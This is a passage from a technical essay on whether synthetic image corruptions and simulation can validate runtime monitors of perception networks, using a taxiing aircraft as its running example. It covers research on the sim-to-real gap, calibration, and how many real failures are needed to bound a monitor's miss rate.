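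Here β gives the accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy reach on shifted images. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test score 70% on new photographs, and those that score 90% score 80%. A model that scores 90% on the standard test and 80% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of zero. A model that scores 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of three percentage points, although it gets fewer of the new photographs right.

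Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected to reproduce the standard test. The correlation was −0.05 for deliberate attacks. No single synthetic measure consistently predicted robustness across the natural test sets, although some, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, did better than others.

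The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Agnihotri's team compared raw scores, which include any general advantage of a better network, while Taori's team subtracted that advantage. Among ordinary classifiers, standard accuracy alone predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so raw scores on two test sets can correlate strongly even if the two kinds of change have nothing in common. The real conditions also differed. ACDC contains the kind of weather that some of the corruptions imitate, whereas new photographs differ from old ones in ways that nobody designed a corruption to imitate. For the taxiing aircraft, the Agnihotri study is more relevant to snow and the Taori study to an unfamiliar runway.

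*Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same authors, suggests that how the corruption is made also matters. It tests systems that work out a camera's path from its video. With simple edits to the images of a recorded drive, DPVO was more accurate than DROID-SLAM in 30 of 43 settings. With effects that followed the scene's depth or the camera's physics more closely, DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33 settings. The paper then compares combined effects, such as rain plus altered contrast, to real drives. In this comparison, a positive number means that DROID-SLAM had the smaller error.

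| Real drive | Synthetic stand-in | Lead of DROID-SLAM, synthetic | Lead of DROID-SLAM, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy afternoon | Rain and contrast | 18.0 m | 16.4 m |
| Winter morning | Fog and contrast | 2.3 m | 5.2 m |
| Evening | Brightness and contrast | 5.5 m | −10.9 m |

A developer relying on the stand-ins would have chosen the right tracker in two of three cases. This is weak evidence, since coin tosses would get at least two right half the time, and each real condition is a single drive on a different route. It is clearer that the evening stand-in would have led the developer to the wrong tracker.

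Higher severity also did not reliably mean greater difficulty. As synthetic rain went from the lowest severity to the highest, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 m to 87.9 m.

### Whether the same images fail

Even a perfect correlation across networks doesn't show that synthetic and real conditions cause errors on the same images. Suppose five networks process the same 100 scenes in synthetic and in real fog, and fail on 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 scenes respectively in both. The correlation between their synthetic and real scores is 1. But the first network might fail on scenes 1 to 10 in synthetic fog and on scenes 91 to 100 in real fog, and each of the others might also fail on two entirely different sets of scenes. A monitor that had learned a network's error labels from synthetic fog would then flag only scenes that the network handles correctly in real fog.

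In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested, image by image, whether synthetic corruptions predict real failures. They used 44 image classifiers and data sets of pictures that a camera had rephotographed, from a screen or a print, under many settings. For each original picture that a classifier got right, they made 18 synthetically corrupted versions and averaged the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. A low average predicted that the classifier would fail on the rephotographed picture.

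The prediction was useful for mild recaptures, with an AUROC of 0.854 for screens and 0.801 for prints. If a tester could recapture only a fifth of the pictures, picking those with the lowest averages would find 67% of the screen failures and 45% of the print failures. Picking those with the lowest confidence on the clean picture would find 58% and 36%, and picking at random would find about 20% of each.

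Wei and colleagues also replaced each picture's synthetic score with that of another picture of the same class. The AUROC fell to 0.55 and 0.58, so most of the information was about the individual picture rather than its class.

The prediction was close to chance for the most extreme prints, with an AUROC of 0.512. Even for mild prints, more than half the failures were outside the selected fifth. Synthetic results can therefore help a tester decide where to look first for real failures, but this evidence doesn't justify replacing real labels with them.

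### From a simulated car to a physical one

These studies used still images or recorded drives. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared complete runs. They drove a 1:16 scale car round an 11 m track, and a simulated copy of the car round a simulated copy of the track, with matched camera settings. They tested three lane-keeping networks, each in two versions, one trained on simulated images and one on real images.

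In normal driving, the distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the simulated and physical cars, but the distributions of their sideways positions differed. The physical car took sharper turns and corrected its course more often. A tester who compared only the steering angles would have concluded that the simulation reproduced the driving well.

Uncertainty did not transfer either. The researchers measured it as the variance of repeated predictions on the same input, each made with random parts of the network switched off. It was generally higher on the physical car than in simulation, although the difference ranged from negligible to large depending on the network. An alarm threshold based on uncertainty measured in simulation could therefore cause too many false alarms on the real car.

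The team then ran 285 combinations of network, image corruption and severity in both settings and rated how badly each run failed. The rating was the same in 165 combinations (58%), worse on the physical car in 76 (27%) and worse in simulation in 44 (15%). Under deliberate attacks, however, 16 of 36 combinations had a worse result in simulation and none had a worse result on the physical car.

The important cases for a monitor's labels are those that looked safe in simulation. The paper analyses 86 settings in which the simulated car finished its lap without leaving the track. In 25 of them (29%), the physical car left the track, so the simulated outcome label was wrong. The simulated uncertainty values did not carry over to the physical car, but their order still helped to find these failures. Physically testing only the 42 settings with above-median uncertainty would have found 21 of the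 25 failures, while testing 42 settings chosen at random would find about 12.

The experiment used a small car on one track without traffic, and networks from before 2021. Its percentages can't be applied to a modern vehicle, but comparing matched runs is still a good design.

### Confidence calibrated on the wrong simulator

A more recent study tests a calibrated uncertainty estimate on SPEED+, a benchmark for estimating a spacecraft's position and orientation from a camera image. The training images come from a simulator, and the real test images show a physical model of the spacecraft under either diffuse light, like that reflected from the Earth, or a harsh beam that imitates direct sun. The distances match across the sets, so the extra difficulty comes from appearance. The simulator uses a simple shading formula that misses the bright reflections from foil and metal, the hard shadows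 and the saturated pixels.

Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained networks on the synthetic images and calibrated a cone of orientations around each estimate to contain the true orientation 90% of the time. The table shows how often the cone contained it, for networks whose last stage adapted to the synthetic images during training. With augmentation, training also included random changes in brightness and contrast, artificial glare, blur and noise. Each cell gives the range over three training runs.

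| Test images | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| New synthetic images | 89–90% | 91% |
| Real, diffuse light | 21–27% | 33–38% |
| Real, harsh light | 9–13% | 13–15% |

Calibration worked as intended on synthetic images but failed on real ones, with no outward sign of the failure. In the miss-rate bound for calibrated monitors, a drop in coverage from 90% to 15% would correspond to a difference term of at least 0.75. Restoring 90% coverage in harsh light without augmentation would require widening the cone from about 0.5 to 2.8 radians, or roughly 160° in every direction. The cone would then include 78% of all possible orientations.

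An estimate can have high coverage without being useful. Dolgov's weaker networks, whose image-processing layers stayed fixed during training, had coverage of 53% to 76% on the real images, but their cones were so wide that they included about half of all orientations.

The augmentation injected degradations meant to imitate harsh light and prepare the network for it. In the adapted networks, it reduced the average rotation error in diffuse light from 1.17 to 0.99 radians, with an improvement in every training run, but in harsh light the change was no larger than the variation between runs. Dolgov also updated the networks' internal normalisation using unlabelled real images. This reduced the errors but raised coverage in harsh light only to 11–20%.

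This is one deliberately simple estimator with large errors on real images, so a better one might lose less. But the comparison is easy to repeat for any monitor with a calibrated threshold.

### The same output from different evidence

A network can also produce the right output on a synthetic image by using a different feature from the one it uses on real images. Suppose TaxiNet follows the painted centreline on a real runway but, on the rendered one, uses a sharp edge between grass and asphalt that real runways lack. Its estimates on clean real and rendered images might still agree. If the tester then blurs the centreline in simulation, the network's estimate stays accurate, so the error label is 0, although the same blur on a real runway would cause an error.

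*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for whether a network uses similar evidence in a real image and its synthetic counterpart. The software makes small changes to each image until the network's output has moved by a set amount. The pixels that changed most form a map of the evidence behind the output. The check compares the maps from the two images.

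They applied this to 96 real street images, synthetic counterparts from ten image generators, and three networks, which predicted steering, drivable area and lane lines. Of the 2,880 comparisons, 426 (14.8%) looked faithful in appearance and output but had very different evidence maps. The cutoffs were based on ranks, so 14.8% is not the share of bad simulations. If apparent faithfulness and evidence were unrelated, 13.5% would fall into this group, so agreement in the output was of almost no use for predicting agreement in the evidence.

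The researchers also tested the method on a case with a known answer. They trained one copy of the steering network to read a small patch in the corner of the image, whose brightness encoded the steering angle, and another copy to ignore the patch and use the road. They then set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network. The first copy's evidence map put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times for the second copy's map.

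Maps computed in a second way agreed closely with the first maps for drivable area (a rank correlation of 0.874) but hardly at all for steering (0.128) and lane lines (0.109). Safaei and colleagues therefore recommend the method for finding suspicious scenes, not for certifying a simulator. A tester could use it to choose which rendered runway images to examine by eye.

### Generated failures and a separate real session

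The most direct test is to train a detector with synthetic failures and score it on real ones. In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) did this for a two-armed robot that picks up reels, passes them from one arm to the other and stacks them. They used a video-generating model to show what the arm movements from a real failure would do in the opening scene of a successful attempt.

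Injecting the movements of a failure into a new scene did not always produce the intended failure. Of 108 candidates, 75 became failure clips for training, and six of those showed a different failure than intended. The researchers therefore labelled each clip by what it showed. Labels based on the injected movements would have been wrong for at least those six.

They trained detectors on 66 real recordings, with and without the 75 clips, and tested them on a separate real session with 36 failures and 41 clean runs.

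| Training data | Failures detected | Clean runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 25 of 36 | 41 of 41 |
| Real, as many normal as failure moments | 21 of 36 | 4 of 41 |
| Real, five normal moments per failure moment | 28 of 36 | 5 of 41 |
| Real and generated | 33 of 36 | 0 of 41 |

The generated clips seem to have helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. Changing only the sampling and weighting of the real data and the length of training raised the number of detected failures by seven. The step that added the clips raised it by five more, but that step also changed the sampling and the length of training.

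The test labels are another weakness. People reviewed only some of them, and they corrected labels and excluded recordings after looking at false alarms. Some of those corrections were probably right, but checking mainly the apparent false alarms tends to make a detector look better than it is, because reviewers don't look as hard for wrong labels among its apparent successes.

### Listing the causes of real failures

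To find out how much of the real problem a synthetic test covers, the tester can use the operating logs to list the cause of every known perception failure. The list should give physical causes, not just how the image looks. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) takes this approach to image degradations. *CrowdCC* (2026), a crowd-counting benchmark, similarly keeps corruptions separate even when they affect networks in similar ways, because similar scores can have different causes.

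The next step is to mark which causes the simulator can produce. For the taxiing aircraft, the list might begin like this:

| Cause of failure | Does image noise or blur reproduce it? | What the simulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic noise in low light | Partly | Noise that depends on brightness |
| Rain or dirt on the lens | Partly | Marks that persist between frames |
| Fog | Partly | Fading that increases with distance |
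| Low sun on a wet runway | No | Reflections and saturated pixels |
| The aircraft's own shadow | No | Correct sun position and aircraft shape |
| Side marking that resembles the centreline | No | The runway's actual markings |
| Gust that turns the aircraft outwards | No | Wind, and steering that affects the next image |
| Delay between image and steering command | No | The timing of the real computer |
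| Unknown | Unknown | Cannot be specified yet |

Suppose the logs contain 40 failures, and the injected test includes the causes of 12 of them. If the monitor catches 95% of injected failures and the same share of those 12, its recall on all 40 could still be anywhere from 28.5% to 98.5%, depending on how many of the other 28 it catches. More injected runs of the same kind would not narrow this range.

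For causes the simulator can produce, the severity should match real conditions. *CrowdCC* measured two visual properties of rain and two of snow in real photographs. It accepted a synthetic severity only if the corresponding value lay between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real ones. This is better than judging by eye, although a synthetic image can match real ones on such measures and still affect a network differently.

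Logs also miss failures that nobody noticed. In synthetic tests by Thomas and colleagues, an older tracker returned no usable path in 39 of 101 attempts, which any log would show. The two learned trackers always returned a path, but it was often more than 100 m off. Testers can look for such errors by comparing stored estimates with an independent record, such as a precise GPS track processed after the run.

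### Replaying real failures in simulation

Marking a cause as "can produce" is only a claim until the simulator reproduces a real failure. A replay has four steps:

1. Rebuild the position, heading, light and weather from the log.
2. Render an image at each recorded state without letting the network steer. Compare the network's estimate and the monitor's risk score on each real image with those on its rendered copy.
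3. Let the network steer from a state several seconds before the failure, and check whether the aircraft leaves the runway again.
4. Repeat the process with safe runs from the same log, in case the simulator causes failures that did not happen.

Step 2 shows how the simulation differs from the real failure. If the position error is 3.8 m on the real image but 0.2 m on the rendered one, the simulator lacks whatever misled the network. If the error is 3.6 m on the rendered image but the monitor's score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the simulator has reproduced the perception error without the sign that the monitor responds to. A test in simulation would then underestimate the monitor. Simulation can also overestimate the monitor, when a rendering artefact sets off the alarm.

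Developers often adjust a simulator until it reproduces a logged failure. This improves the simulator, but that failure can no longer serve as evidence that the simulator is realistic. Developers should therefore hold back some logged failures while adjusting the simulator and replay them once at the end.

### A real test set kept apart

The final score should come from real runs that were not used for training, setting thresholds, choosing severities or adjusting the simulator. These runs should come from different days and, if possible, different runways. If the developer changes the monitor because of a poor result, those runs have become tuning data, and the next version needs new ones.

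Dolgov followed a strict version of this rule. No real image influenced training or the choice of network. For every experiment added after review, Dolgov wrote down a prediction and a decision rule before opening the result. Five of those rules led to weaker or more qualified claims than the first version of the paper had made. The equivalent for a monitor is to fix the labels, exclusions and required recall in writing before anyone sees its alarms.

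Failures that the tester found by following synthetic scores also need to be treated separately. The methods of Wei's and Stocco's teams find real failures efficiently because they search where synthetic results are poor. A collection built this way will contain too few failures that don't show up in simulation, so the recall measured on it may be too high.

### How many real failures are enough

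Suppose the monitor catches all of n independent real failures. If its true miss rate were u, the probability of this result would be (1 − u)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of u at which that probability is 5%:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The limit for 30 failures is 9.5%, so the monitor could still miss nearly one failure in ten. To show a miss rate below 1%, the monitor has to catch all of 299 failures. The table gives the number of failures needed if the monitor misses none, one or two.

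| Miss rate to rule out | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the number of failures in advance, because adding more after each miss until the result looks good enough would make the limit invalid.

If one taxi run in 1,000 contains a perception failure, collecting 300 failures takes about 300,000 runs. A test on a few real failures can expose a bad monitor, but mediocre monitors often pass it. For example, a monitor that misses 5% of failures has a 21% chance of catching 30 in a row.

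The same calculation applies to the FailureGen results. Three misses in 36 failures give an upper limit of about 20% for the miss rate, and no alarms in 41 clean runs give an upper limit of 7% for the false-alarm rate. Both limits assume independent runs, which is doubtful when all of them come from one recording session.

The limit is much higher for a single cause. If three of the 30 failures began with an outward turn and the monitor caught all three, the upper limit on its miss rate for turns alone is 63%.
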